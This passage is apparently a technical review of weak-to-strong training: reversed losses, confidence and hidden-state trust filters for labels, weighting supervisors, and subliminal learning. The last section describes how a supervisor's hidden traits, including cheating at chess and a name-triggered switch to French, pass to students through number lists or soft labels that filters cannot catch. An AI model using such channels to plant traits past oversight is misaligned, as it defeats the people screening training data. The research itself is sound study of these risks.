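Reversing the loss only delays the student's learning of a wrong label, whereas the confidence loss at a high weight can prevent it. Reverse KL, like cross-entropy, is lowest when the student's probabilities match the label's. Reverse cross-entropy is lowest when the student is certain of the label's more probable answer, so under a wrong label the student's probability of the right answer keeps falling towards 0. With equal learning rates and small steps, a label that gives the right answer a probability of 0.1 takes about 40% longer to bring the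 student's probability of that answer from 0.95 to 0.5 under reverse KL than under cross-entropy, and 2.5 times as long under reverse cross-entropy. If the label gives the right answer a probability of 0.45, reverse cross-entropy takes about ten times as long as cross-entropy.

Neither reversed loss can use thresholded labels directly, because a label of exactly 0 or 1 makes the loss infinite, even when the label is right. The usual fix is to clip the labels, for example to 0.01 and 0.99. Under reverse cross-entropy, a label clipped to 0.01 produces a gradient of size 4.6 × q(1 − q) on the student's logit, and one clipped to 0.000001 produces a gradient three times as large. The clipping value therefore determines how strongly a label affects the student, as the supervisor's confidence would with soft labels.

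### One extreme label can outvote three

When a student can't tell a group of inputs apart, cross-entropy trains it to output the mean of the labels' probabilities, while reverse KL trains it to output the mean of their logits. Reverse cross-entropy trains it to put all its probability on whichever answer is more likely under the mean logit.

For example, a supervisor might give "yes" a probability of 0.9 on three such inputs and 0.001 on a fourth, when the true answer to all four is "yes". The mean probability is 0.68, so an ordinary student answers "yes" to all four. A student trained with reverse KL averages the logits instead, which are 2.2 for each right label and −6.9 for the wrong one. Their mean is slightly negative, so this student gives "yes" a probability of 0.48 and gets all four wrong.

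Raising the supervisor's temperature wouldn't help, because it divides all four logits by the same number. Clipping the labels so that none falls below 0.05 would help, because the wrong label's logit would then be only −2.9 and the three right labels would outweigh it. If the supervisor is instead less confident when it is wrong, reverse KL does better than cross-entropy. With two right labels at 0.9 and three wrong ones at 0.45, the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.68 under reverse KL and 0.63 under cross-entropy.

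Yao and colleagues argued for reverse KL because they considered a weak supervisor's small probabilities unreliable. They list this kind of amplification among their method's limitations, warning that reverse KL may magnify extreme noise and the supervisor's biases.

### What the theory guarantees

Yao and colleagues independently prove the same kind of misfit bound as Mulgund and Pabbaraju for reverse KL, again for a convex class that contains the truth. Training with reverse KL minimises the divergence that this bound uses as the misfit, while training with ordinary cross-entropy does not. When the student learns from n examples and can't quite represent the truth, the bound gains terms proportional to 1/√n and to the square root of the best possible student's error. The guarantee doesn't strictly cover the networks in their experiments, because those networks don't form a convex class.

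Xu and colleagues removed the assumptions about convexity and truth by averaging over many supervisors. These come from training the same small model on different samples or with different random seeds. On average, the student's loss is at most the supervisor's loss minus the misfit, plus a remainder. The remainder is zero if the student matches the average of the supervisors that could have produced that student, in which case it has learned what they share rather than the peculiarities of one.

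In a linear example, they show that a very wide student's remainder vanishes while its misfit stays above zero. With half as many training examples as input dimensions, the misfit approaches half the variance of the supervisor's weights. But only errors that differ between supervisors average out this way. When Xu and colleagues measured students' losses, the part that varied between training runs was much smaller than the part that did not.

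The cross-entropy version of their bound includes the student's entropy as a term that raises its loss. They conclude that confident students are more likely to outperform their supervisors, and note that the auxiliary confidence loss encourages such confidence. But the remainder also grows with the student's distance from the truth, so confidence in wrong answers does not help.

Xu and colleagues also squeeze the labels towards one half by a factor α. They prove that on two-answer questions, the best student for the squeezed labels under reverse cross-entropy is also the best for the original labels. The proof assumes that the original labels are almost certain. When confidences are mixed, squeezing can change the student's answer. In the group of four above, α = 0.1 moves the labels to 0.54 and 0.45 and makes the mean logit positive, so the student now answers "yes".

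The pulls also help explain why reverse cross-entropy stayed accurate in their experiments even at α = 0.001. Under cross-entropy or reverse KL, a label of 0.5005 starts to pull a student back as soon as its output passes 0.5005. Under reverse cross-entropy, the pull is tiny but always points the same way. Xu and colleagues found that reverse cross-entropy produced smaller gradients than the ordinary loss, but the gradients pointed in more consistent directions and the student ended up further from its starting weights.

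### Reversed losses in practice

Yao and colleagues compared the losses on two preference datasets, one about harmless replies and one about helpful ones. Each student trained on 4,000 weakly labelled pairs of replies, and the results are averages of three runs. With GPT-2 models, reverse KL beat forward KL in all 12 combinations of dataset, supervisor and student, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With the Pythia family, the reversed losses did better in only 7 of 12.

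They suggest that Pythia supervisors give less noisy probabilities to wrong answers because they are more capable. That can't be the whole explanation, because the argument about small probabilities doesn't apply to comparisons with only two answers. A more likely source of the gains on these datasets is the weaker pull toward the supervisor's labels when the student is confident.

They also combined reverse cross-entropy with the auxiliary confidence loss at a weight of 0.2, using GPT-2 models on the harmlessness data. This combination consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy with the same auxiliary loss.

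Xu and colleagues used the same two sources of preference data with GPT-2 and Qwen models, and found that the benefit depended on the task. Reverse cross-entropy beat the ordinary loss for all six pairs of models on helpfulness, where accuracy was between 66% and 70%. On harmlessness, where accuracy was above 92%, it did so for only one pair. The auxiliary confidence loss showed exactly the same pattern. Both losses may help more when the supervisor makes many mistakes, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

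They then used reverse cross-entropy only for the 5% to 30% of labels the supervisor was least confident in, and ordinary cross-entropy for the rest.

| Task and models | Cross-entropy | Reverse cross-entropy | Auxiliary confidence loss | Reverse for low-confidence labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, Qwen 1.8B to 14B | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| Helpfulness, Qwen 1.8B to 14B | 66.0% | 67.5% | 67.7% | 69.2% |
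| ImageNet, AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 61.7% | 44.7% | 61.7% | 61.7% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet to ViT-B/8 | 66.7% | 54.6% | 68.1% | 70.0% |

In every comparison on the preference data, either this method or a weighted sum of the two cross-entropies came first or tied for first. Some of that lead is probably due to selection, because Xu and colleagues report the best of four settings for the method in the last column, five for the weighted sum and six for the auxiliary loss, while plain cross-entropy has no such settings.

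Reverse cross-entropy did badly on its own with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One likely reason is that its gradient on each class's logit is proportional to the student's probability for that class, which is about 0.001 when the last layer is untrained. If the label gives 0.7 to one class and spreads the rest evenly, the gradient on that class's logit is about 90 times as large with ordinary cross-entropy. The reversed loss therefore slows learning early in training, when the student has no answers worth keeping. Using it only for low-confidence labels avoids most of this problem, because the student can learn the task from the other labels.

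## Filtering labels when the supervisor is confidently wrong

One can try to remove wrong labels before training, with the supervisor's confidence as the obvious guide to which ones are wrong. Burns and colleagues tested this by training students only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class where the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. The labels were typically well calibrated, so the confident ones should have been correct more often.

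### Cleaner labels, but fewer and easier examples

Suppose a calibrated supervisor's confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. It is right on 60% of all questions and on 69% of the tenth where it is most confident. If its confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 instead, those figures are 75% and 97.5%. Keeping only the most confident tenth therefore raises label accuracy by 9 points in the first case and 22.5 in the second, yet the second case is in the range where Burns and colleagues found no benefit from filtering. This is probably because a strong student already overrides many mistakes in labels of that quality, so filtering helps less while still discarding at least 80% of the examples.

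The labels that a confidence filter discards can be useful in bulk. Suppose a supervisor is right 55% of the time on 1,000 similar questions with the same true answer, and a strict filter would discard all of its labels for them. If the supervisor's mistakes are independent, the majority of its thresholded labels will be right with a probability above 99.9%. In that case, a student that learns the majority answer gets all 1,000 questions right.

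Soft labels already do part of what the filter does, because a label near 0.5 has only a weak effect on the student. That might explain the result on the language benchmarks, but Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in chess, where thresholding the labels gave low-confidence moves as much weight as high-confidence ones.

Confident labels also tend to belong to easy examples. Burns and colleagues measured the effect of ease alone by training models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. These models did well on the average puzzle, but on the hardest puzzles they were no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, with correct labels and a fixed number of examples, including harder examples generally raised accuracy.

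### Confidence on unfamiliar data

A confidence filter depends on the supervisor being less confident when it is wrong, and this can stop being true when the data change. In *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model to find the names of people, organisations and places in financial filings. On new filings, the model made at least one error in 34.3% of sentences, but among the 40% of sentences where it was most confident, the error rate was below 2%. On financial news, the error rate was 58.8% overall and between 15% and 25% in a small confident subset. On social media posts, the error rate was about 95%, and no measure of confidence picked out a clean subset large enough to be useful.

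They also estimated confidence by sampling five outputs and counting how many contained each name. These estimates were much better calibrated than the model's probabilities. But on both kinds of unfamiliar text, accuracy dropped for the names on which the samples agreed most, so repeated sampling would have given some of the worst labels the highest confidence.

The probability of the whole output failed for a different reason. The model wrote its answers in a fixed format, so most tokens were brackets and field names, which it predicted with near certainty on any text. On social media text, the average token probability stayed above 0.9 even for wrong answers. Anyone who filters generated text by its overall probability could have the same problem.

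Asking a model how confident it is can be even less informative. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports that a small model deployed on consumer devices gave an average confidence of 98.8% on factual questions, whether it was right or wrong. The probability that a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one (the ROC AUC, or AUROC) was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance level.

### A trust score from the supervisor's hidden state

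A team at Johns Hopkins University tried to solve this problem in *Trust Functions* by using the supervisor's internal state instead of its output. They ran the supervisor on a dataset with known answers and marked each answer right or wrong. They then trained a small network to predict these marks from the supervisor's hidden state, the list of numbers its last layer computes, at the final token of the answer. On data without known answers, the network gave each label a trust score between 0 and 1, and the student trained on the labels with the highest scores.

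The student trains on hard labels, which include neither the supervisor's confidence nor the trust score. The score is an estimated probability that the label is right, so it could also be used to build a soft label. The team mention weighting examples by trust as an option but tested only filtering.

For multiple-choice questions, the trust function was trained on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and scored labels on five other question sets. For competition mathematics, it was trained on one set of problems and scored labels on another. For chess, it was trained on some puzzles and scored labels on others from the same source. The paper reports recovery, which uses the student's accuracy before training as its baseline. The PGRs below use the supervisor's accuracy instead, as elsewhere in this report.

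| Task and models | Supervisor | Student before training | Random labels | Most confident labels | Most trusted labels | True labels | PGR, random → trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 75.1% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 0.83 → 0.99 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% | 87.1% | 87.0% | 0.97 → 1.00 |
| Competition maths, Qwen3 1.7B to 4B | 4.3% | 10.9% | 19.6% | 20.7% | 22.0% | 22.9% | 0.82 → 0.95 |
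| School competition maths, Gemma 3 1B to Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 45.8% | 43.0% | 41.3% | 51.1% | 51.7% | −0.07 → 0.92 |
| Chess, OLMo2 1B to 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 40.7% | 41.5% | 54.5% | 0.38 → 0.50 |
| Chess, Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 39.9% | 0.95 → 1.13 |

The fourth row is the best evidence about confident mistakes. The student did worse after training on the supervisor's most confident answers than after training on random ones or not training at all. Training on the most trusted answers worked almost as well as training on true labels. In the first row, PGR overstates how good the unfiltered labels were, because most of the 0.83 reflects what the student could do before training.

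Within each row, every student trained on the same number of examples. This isolates the quality of the selection, but it removes the loss of training data that limited the filter in the experiments by Burns and colleagues. In practice, the alternative to a filtered subset is the whole pool of weak labels. The team also used true labels from the target data to set the number of examples for multiple choice and mathematics, but not to choose which ones to keep.

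They propose a way to set the cutoff that needs fewer labels. Using 3,000 labelled chess puzzles, they looked for the lowest trust score above which an upper bound on the error rate stayed under 10%. With about 474 puzzles above the cutoff, the bound adds a safety margin of 4.9 percentage points to the measured error rate, so the measured rate could be at most 5.1%. The filter then kept 16% of the remaining pool, with an error rate below 10%. Fully correcting for having tried 3,000 cutoffs would double the margin, and no cutoff would qualify.

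### How well trust transfers

With the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor, the trust function reached an average AUROC of 0.92 on the five new question sets. The AUROC was almost exactly 1 on OpenBookQA and both parts of ARC, a set of school science questions, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. The usual MMLU training set of about 100,000 questions includes questions from other benchmarks, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the team did not remove the overlap, the trust function's training data already included the right answers to many of those questions, and the two lower figures better indicate how well it would perform on new data.

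On the mathematics problems, the AUROC was 0.83, and 31% of the labels that the filter kept were still wrong. The filter also selected mostly easier problems. The two hardest of five difficulty bands made up 67% of the pool but only 12% of the selection. In those two bands, where the supervisor was weakest, about four in five of the labels that the filter kept were wrong.

When the team trained the trust function on chess and applied it to multiple-choice questions, the AUROC fell to 0.56, close to chance. The known answers therefore have to come from a task with the same format.

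In the chess tests, AUROC also rose with the number of known answers, from 0.76 with 100 labelled puzzles to 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000. But 50,000 labelled puzzles would be enough to train the student directly, as the true-label comparison did. The method makes most sense when labels are plentiful for one dataset but scarce for the one that matters.

### Why the selected labels worked

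In chess, the trust function also tended to select easier puzzles. To measure this effect, the team drew random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty as the trusted ones. For the 1.7-billion-parameter student, matching difficulty alone raised accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% from trusted labels. For the 14-billion-parameter student, it lowered accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%, while trusted labels gave 44.1%. Easier examples therefore explain most of the gain for the small student but none of it for the large one.

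They also kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the supervisor's moves with the official solutions, which changed 4.7% of the labels. The largest student then scored 43.6%, slightly less than with the supervisor's moves. Where the supervisor's move differed from the official solution, the chess engine Stockfish often rated the supervisor's move as stronger. Training on official solutions to random puzzles gave only 39.9%, so most of the advantage over true labels came from the choice of puzzles.

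The AUROC depends heavily on which token the hidden state comes from. It was 0.74 at the last token of the question, before the supervisor had answered, and 0.96 at the last token of the answer. The earlier state contains some information about how hard the puzzle is, but the later one also includes the chosen move.

It is less clear that hidden states add much to a good measure of confidence. The trust function learned from labelled examples, which the plain confidence filter did not have. Giving the supervisor five worked examples before measuring its confidence brought the confidence-filtered Qwen students to within 0.6 points of the trust-filtered ones, although the largest OLMo2 student was still 3 points behind. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) trained a single error predictor on the combined information available from a model's output.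 Adding hidden states improved its AUROC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice.

Question difficulty may account for part of the information in hidden states. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests predictions made early in a model's reasoning, before it has settled on an answer. Once the baseline includes question difficulty, hidden states add little when comparing answers to different questions, which is mostly what a label filter does. They still help separate a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

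### Replacing labels with the student's answers

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, sometimes replace the supervisor's label with the student's own answer, rather than discard the example as a filter would. They train a classifier on the student to estimate the probability that it can answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise, it trains on the supervisor's soft label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions. By contrast, a confidence loss gives the student's answer the same weight on every question.

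The classifier needs true labels, which came from ARC in the main experiments. The test datasets were SciQ, BoolQ (reading comprehension) and CosmosQA (common sense), all posed as yes-or-no questions. The table shows the PGR when a model with 1.8 billion parameters supervised one with 14 billion.

| Training | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soft labels | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
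| Auxiliary confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Adjusted soft labels, no classifier | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Classifier trained but not used to choose labels | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Full method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

In the fourth row, training the classifier alongside the main task raised the student's PGR by 0.20 on SciQ and 0.16 on BoolQ, even though the classifier played no part in choosing labels. Much of the full method's gain on those datasets may therefore come from training on correctly labelled questions. The rest of the method accounted for most of the improvement only on CosmosQA.

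The full method still had the highest PGR on all three datasets when the supervisor was GPT-2, a much weaker model. On BoolQ its PGR was 0.15, while the student trained with the confidence loss did worse than its supervisor, with a PGR of −0.11.

### Giving better supervisors more weight

If several supervisors have labelled the same data, the student can rely more on some than on others. Jeon and colleagues designed a method for unfamiliar data in which the student learns from a weighted average of the supervisors' soft labels. Training adjusts both the student and the weights to reduce the same cross-entropy. This loss uses no true labels for the unfamiliar data, although the supervisors learned from true labels on their original data.

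For a fixed student, the loss is the weighted average of each supervisor's cross-entropy with the student's output. The weights therefore shift towards whichever supervisor the student already resembles. The student first learns from the plain average, so the method works if that average is usually right and the best supervisor is confident.

Suppose the true answer is "yes", and three supervisors give it probabilities of 0.95, 0.45 and 0.45. The average is 0.62, so a student that matches it answers correctly. The student's cross-entropy is 0.51 with the first supervisor and 0.74 with each of the others, so the supervisor weights shift towards the one that is right. If the two mistaken supervisors are confident, with labels of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 0.37 and the weights shift towards the mistaken supervisors. Thresholding the first set of labels has the same effect, because the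 labels become 1, 0 and 0 and the average falls to 0.33.

On wildlife camera photographs, tissue slides and satellite images, ordinary training with one supervisor gave an average PGR of 0.02. Averaging three supervisors equally gave 0.10, and learned weights gave 0.16. The learned weights did about as well as training on the best supervisor alone, but identifying that supervisor in advance would require true labels. On the corrupted ImageNet photographs, the student still did worse than its supervisor for two of the 19 types of corruption.

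Jeon and colleagues report that the largest weight usually went to the most accurate supervisor. The exceptions came when the supervisors' accuracies differed more, which is when the choice matters most. The method's success depends on favourable data, since Li and Cai prove that unlabelled data cannot identify which supervisor is best for a student. The method also gives each supervisor one weight for the whole dataset, so it can't remove particular mistakes from a good supervisor's labels. A version with separate weights for every image did worse, with a PGR of 0.12.

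### Blind spots in the filter

The main objection to all these methods is that the filter may miss the same errors as the supervisor. A trust function takes the supervisor's hidden state as input, and a mistaken belief may look the same there as a correct one. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The same strong association between Obama and Chicago produces the right answer when the question is where Obama studied.

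They sorted the wrong answers of two language models by whether they depended on such an association with the subject. For Llama 3 8B, methods that use hidden states to detect errors had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.93 on mistakes that didn't depend on an association, but only 0.48 to 0.69 on mistakes that did. Mistakes that depended on an association made up 16% of the model's mistakes overall and about 29% of its mistakes about the best-known subjects. Similarly, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that a probe fails to detect errors due to gaps in a model's capability more often than it fails to detect near misses.

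A filter can lower the error rate and still leave nearly all the errors that the student would copy. Suppose that, of 1,000 labels, 250 are scattered wrong guesses and 50 are errors from a single misconception. A filter that keeps 600 of the 700 correct labels, 25 of the wrong guesses and 45 of the errors from the misconception cuts the error rate from 30% to about 10%, but the misconception's share of the labels rises from 5% to 6.7%. The student could have averaged out many of the scattered guesses without the filter, as it did with random flips in the experiments by Burns and colleagues, but it would copy the misconception.

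The main evidence against this objection in *Trust Functions* is that its students nearly matched true labels in many settings, which would be hard if the filter had kept many harmful mistakes. The objection is strongest where the results were weaker, on difficult mathematics and with OLMo2 on chess. Jeon and colleagues, whose supervisors normally differed only in their random seeds, tested a more direct remedy by using supervisors with different architectures or different training data. Learned weights still gave the highest average PGR, about 0.10 in both cases, but the gains were smaller than with the original supervisors.

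When the student's own answers replace the labels, any wrong answer that the classifier accepts becomes a training label, and the supervisor can no longer correct it. Lang, Huang and Li address this by testing their classifier on new tasks. After training only on ARC, it separated questions the student could answer from those it couldn't with an AUROC of 0.89 on SciQ and about 0.80 on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, the AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than chance, compared with 0.69 when the classifier had trained on GSM8K itself. Using the ARC classifier to select labels on GSM8K would therefore have been no better than selecting them at random, and correct answers to the GSM8K problems were needed to discover this.

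## Passing on a preference through probabilities or sampled text

Filters are meant to catch wrong labels, but a student can also pick up a trait from labels with no visible mistakes. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists, without the instruction. The copy's preference for owls rose substantially, although the lists contained only numbers. The effect also appeared with supervisors that gave harmful answers, and when code or mathematical reasoning replaced the numbers. Nature published the work in 2026.

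The supervisor's preference is a systematic error that nobody meant to teach. It slightly changes the probabilities of many numbers, but no single number in a list is wrong, so there are no wrong answers for the student to override or for a filter to remove.

### Why unrelated labels can carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues consider a supervisor and a student that start from the same weights. They prove that if the supervisor has taken one small training step towards a trait, then one small step of training on the supervisor's outputs cannot move the student away from that trait, whatever the inputs are.

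A model with two weights shows why. Its output is a weighted sum of an input's two coordinates, and both weights start at 0. Suppose the question about a favourite animal has the coordinates (3, 1), and training on it moves the supervisor's weights to (3, 1). The supervisor's output rises from 0 to 10 on that question and from 0 to 5 on an unrelated input, (1, 2). A student that trains only on the unrelated input, with the supervisor's output of 5 as its target, moves its weights in the direction (1, 2). After one step of size 0.1 they are (0.5, 1), and the student's output on the animal question has risen from 0 to 2.5.

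The student's output on the animal question rises even when the training input lowers the supervisor's output. On (−1, 0) the supervisor gives −3, which moves the student's weights to (0.3, 0) and raises its output on the animal question to 0.9. In each case the rise is the step size times the square of the overlap between the two inputs, and a square can't be negative. Two networks with different starting weights represent the inputs differently, so the square becomes a product of two different overlaps. If these have opposite signs, the student's output falls.

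The theorem covers students that train on the supervisor's logits. Cloud and colleagues point out that their language-model students learned from sampled text, which adds noise, and that the theorem does not cover filtered text.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain why sampled text can still carry a trait. Suppose the trait raises the probability that the supervisor's next digit is 7 from 0.50 to 0.60. A sampled 7 is then evidence for the trait, and any other digit, which the supervisor produces 40% of the time, is evidence against it. Liu and colleagues score each sample by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability with the trait to its probability without it. A 7 scores 0.182 and any other digit scores −0.223, so the average over the supervisor's samples is 0.020. They prove that this average is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so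 it is positive whenever the trait changes the supervisor's probabilities.

The average is a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores, so it takes about 400 samples for the average to be two standard errors from zero. A soft label gives the 0.60 directly.

Their experiments show the same slow accumulation. A sample's score correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.27) with the effect of one training step on that sample. But when they trained students on groups of samples with different average scores, the correlation between a group's average score and how far its student moved towards the trait was 0.77 to 0.85 after 200 steps.

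### Two ways to train on a biased supervisor

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) passed on a preference for a particular animal through both sampled and soft labels. They worked mainly with Pythia-160M, a language model with 160 million parameters, and with variants that had different starting weights or a different order of pretraining data. They also used OLMo models with a billion parameters. None of these models had been further trained as chatbots.

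| | Sampled labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the supervisor's preference | 50 sentences such as "My favorite animal is the dog" | About 8,000 documents that mention the animal's popularity in passing |
| Training text | Lists of numbers, written by the supervisor | Continuations of ordinary text, written by the student |
| Loss | Cross-entropy on each sampled token | Reverse KL over the whole vocabulary |
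| Supervisor of the control students | The model before fine-tuning | The model fine-tuned on documents without animals |

Transfer is the average probability a student assigns to the target animal as the next word, across 50 new sentence beginnings, minus the same average for a control student. If a student's average for "bear" is 0.30 and its control's is 0.01, the transfer is 29 percentage points.

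Any fine-tuning can change a model's preferences, so the researchers needed control students for comparison. The controls also let them distinguish the preference from general damage. Students trained for a long time on numbers became worse at predicting ordinary text, but the control students got worse in much the same way without acquiring the preference.

In the soft-label experiments, Tang and colleagues excluded every continuation that named an animal or used a closely associated word. A larger language model then looked for references to the target animal in the remaining text, and flagged 0.29% of the students' continuations and 0.09% of the controls'. This screen applied only to the text, so the soft label at every position still included the supervisor's probability for "bear", even if the student had written about train timetables. The number lists gave students no such direct information.

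### Faster and more consistent with soft labels

Both methods transferred the preference, but soft labels did so with less training. With soft labels, the median transfer after about 5,000 short continuations was between 9 and 31 points, depending on the animal. With number lists, transfer between copies of the same Pythia model typically peaked after 3 to 10 passes through 10,000 lists. Soft labels were also more consistent. In tests on ten versions of Pythia-160M, every student trained on soft labels had a stronger preference than its control.

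In a separate test, Tang and colleagues varied how many different texts the soft-label students saw while keeping the number of training steps fixed. These students trained on real text with the forward KL, instead of on their own writing with the reverse KL. A few hundred texts, repeated many times, gave about 90% of the transfer from 20,000 texts. One likely reason is that even a short text comes with many labels. Three hundred texts of 128 tokens have 38,400 positions, each with a probability for every one of the 50,304 entries in the vocabulary.

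How well sampled numbers passed on a preference depended heavily on whether the student was a copy of the supervisor's original model. Tang and colleagues tried many training settings and counted the students whose preference was stronger than that of every comparable control.

| Supervisor and student (sampled numbers) | Students above every control | Median transfer among those students |
|---|---|---|
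| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Chance alone would rarely have put more than about 2% of the students in the fourth row above every control, so transfer between different models is real. It is easy to miss because more than four in five of those students showed no clear effect. This may be why Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 and concluded that transfer requires a shared base model.

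With soft labels, students had no consistent advantage when they shared a base model with their supervisor. The preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including pairs from different model families. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more from the other model than from a supervisor built from its own base.

Pythia-160M passed its preference to every larger Pythia model tested, up to 2.8 billion parameters, about as well as to a copy of itself, but it learned little from any of them. Weak-to-strong training also uses a smaller model to teach a larger one, and in these tests the student's greater size did not keep it from learning the weak supervisor's preference.

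The ability to pass on a preference also develops separately from the ability to acquire one. With soft labels, supervisors built from a Pythia model at step 2,000 of pretraining influenced students from much later in pretraining. Late supervisors had stronger preferences but almost no effect on a student from step 2,000. A transfer may therefore fail only because that student was unresponsive, and the same labels could still affect another student.

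### What carries the preference

For the number lists, Tang and colleagues tested whether the frequencies of the numbers alone could pass on the preference. They counted how often each number came first in the biased supervisor's lists, then replaced every number in the unbiased model's lists with a random draw from those frequencies. This removed any connection between a number and its neighbours or the prompt.

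Across three Pythia models and four animals, these artificial lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer. In four OLMo models with a preference for elephants, they kept only 5% to 36%. Transfer also depended on which numbers were common. When the researchers kept the same set of frequencies but assigned them to different numbers of the same length, transfer fell close to zero in five of six comparisons.

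The Pythia figures probably overstate how much of the original signal came from the frequencies. The supervisors' own lists usually contained just over one number, while the artificial ones contained about ten, so each artificial list gave the student more draws. For the dog preference in Pythia-160M, ten draws kept 62% of the transfer and one draw kept 29%. Earlier studies also found that shuffling numbers between lists removed most of the transfer in larger chat models, which suggests that order and context matter more in those models.

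With soft labels, Tang and colleagues varied how many of the supervisor's most probable tokens counted in the loss. Transfer was highest when they kept 5 to 30 tokens, and lower when they kept the entire vocabulary. The opposite happened with memorised random labels, where removing even one small probability could prevent full recovery.

One possible explanation is that the biased supervisor ranked words related to the animal among its ten most probable tokens over a hundred times as often as the original model did. A truncated loss also trains the student to give the tokens it keeps higher probabilities than the supervisor gave them. Suppose the supervisor's top ten tokens have a combined probability of 0.60, including 0.03 for "bear". The loss is lowest when the student gives "bear" a probability of 0.03/0.60, or 0.05, and gives zero probability to tokens outside the top ten.

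Tang and colleagues then removed the names of ten animals from the loss and kept the ten most probable of the remaining tokens. Transfer between copies of Pythia-160M fell sharply but stayed above the control level. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to a model with 410 million parameters. Much of the soft-label transfer was therefore direct teaching: the student learned to expect "bear" because the labels gave it a higher probability. That would also explain why the two models did not need to be copies, since "bear" means the same thing in both. The transfer that remained between copies could come from subtler changes in the probabilities, or from related words that stayed in the loss.

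A trait can also pass through soft labels that contain no words related to it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of a 27-billion-parameter model so that it cheated in almost every game of a chess test. The altered model then wrote lists of numbers, and copies of the original model learned from its probabilities for the 29 tokens that can appear in such lists. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of unaltered or randomly altered supervisors tried to cheat in at most 7.3%.

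### How much of the difference comes from the labels

The experiments with animal preferences do not isolate the effect of soft labels, because the two sets of students trained on different text with different losses. In the main comparisons, their supervisors had also acquired their preferences in different ways.

The last difference matters because two equally biased supervisors can pass on very different amounts of their bias. When Tang and colleagues moved the sentences about bears from the end of each training document to the beginning, the supervisor's preference stayed about the same, but its students inherited far less of it. Documents written in the first person gave the supervisor a stronger preference than documents in the third person, but led to less transfer.

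In other tests, a supervisor trained on the short preference sentences could also pass on its preference through soft labels, and soft labels worked with real text and with the forward KL. But there is no reported test of a student trained on tokens sampled from one of the document-trained supervisors. Running that test on the same text as the soft-label students would show how much the extra probabilities contribute.

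Dubiński and colleagues compared the two more closely, using a harder trait. They trained a supervisor to imitate a small random neural network that turns four whole numbers into four others. The supervisor then continued lists of words and answered unrelated instructions. They trained two copies of the original model on this text with the same settings, one on the supervisor's 32 most probable tokens at each position and the other on the tokens it had sampled. They removed digits and words related to the task from both the text and the soft labels.

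| | Share of the variation in the answers explained | Answers in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.1% |
| Student, sampled labels | 0.00 | 100% |
| Student, soft labels | 0.38 | 100% |
| Supervisor | 0.92 | – |

Both students learned to answer with four whole numbers, but only the soft-label student learned anything about which numbers were correct. A linear formula fitted to the correct answers would explain 0.27 of the variation, less than this student did, so the student had learned more than a rough trend. But on two other random networks, soft-label students reached only 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula. The sampled-label student might also have done better with settings chosen for it.

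Sampled text was enough to strengthen an ability the student already had. After a supervisor had learned to count letters, training a student on the supervisor's answers to unrelated instructions raised the student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%. Accuracy reached 59.8% when the researchers trained only the attention layers of both models. A control student that learned from the original model's answers scored 26.6%.

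### Sampled text as a safeguard

Sampled labels contain less information than probabilities, so using them slows the transfer of unwanted traits, but enough samples can make up for this. In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the supervisor answered in French if a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. Students that learned from its probabilities on 90,000 lists of numbers answered in French for 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name and never for other prompts.

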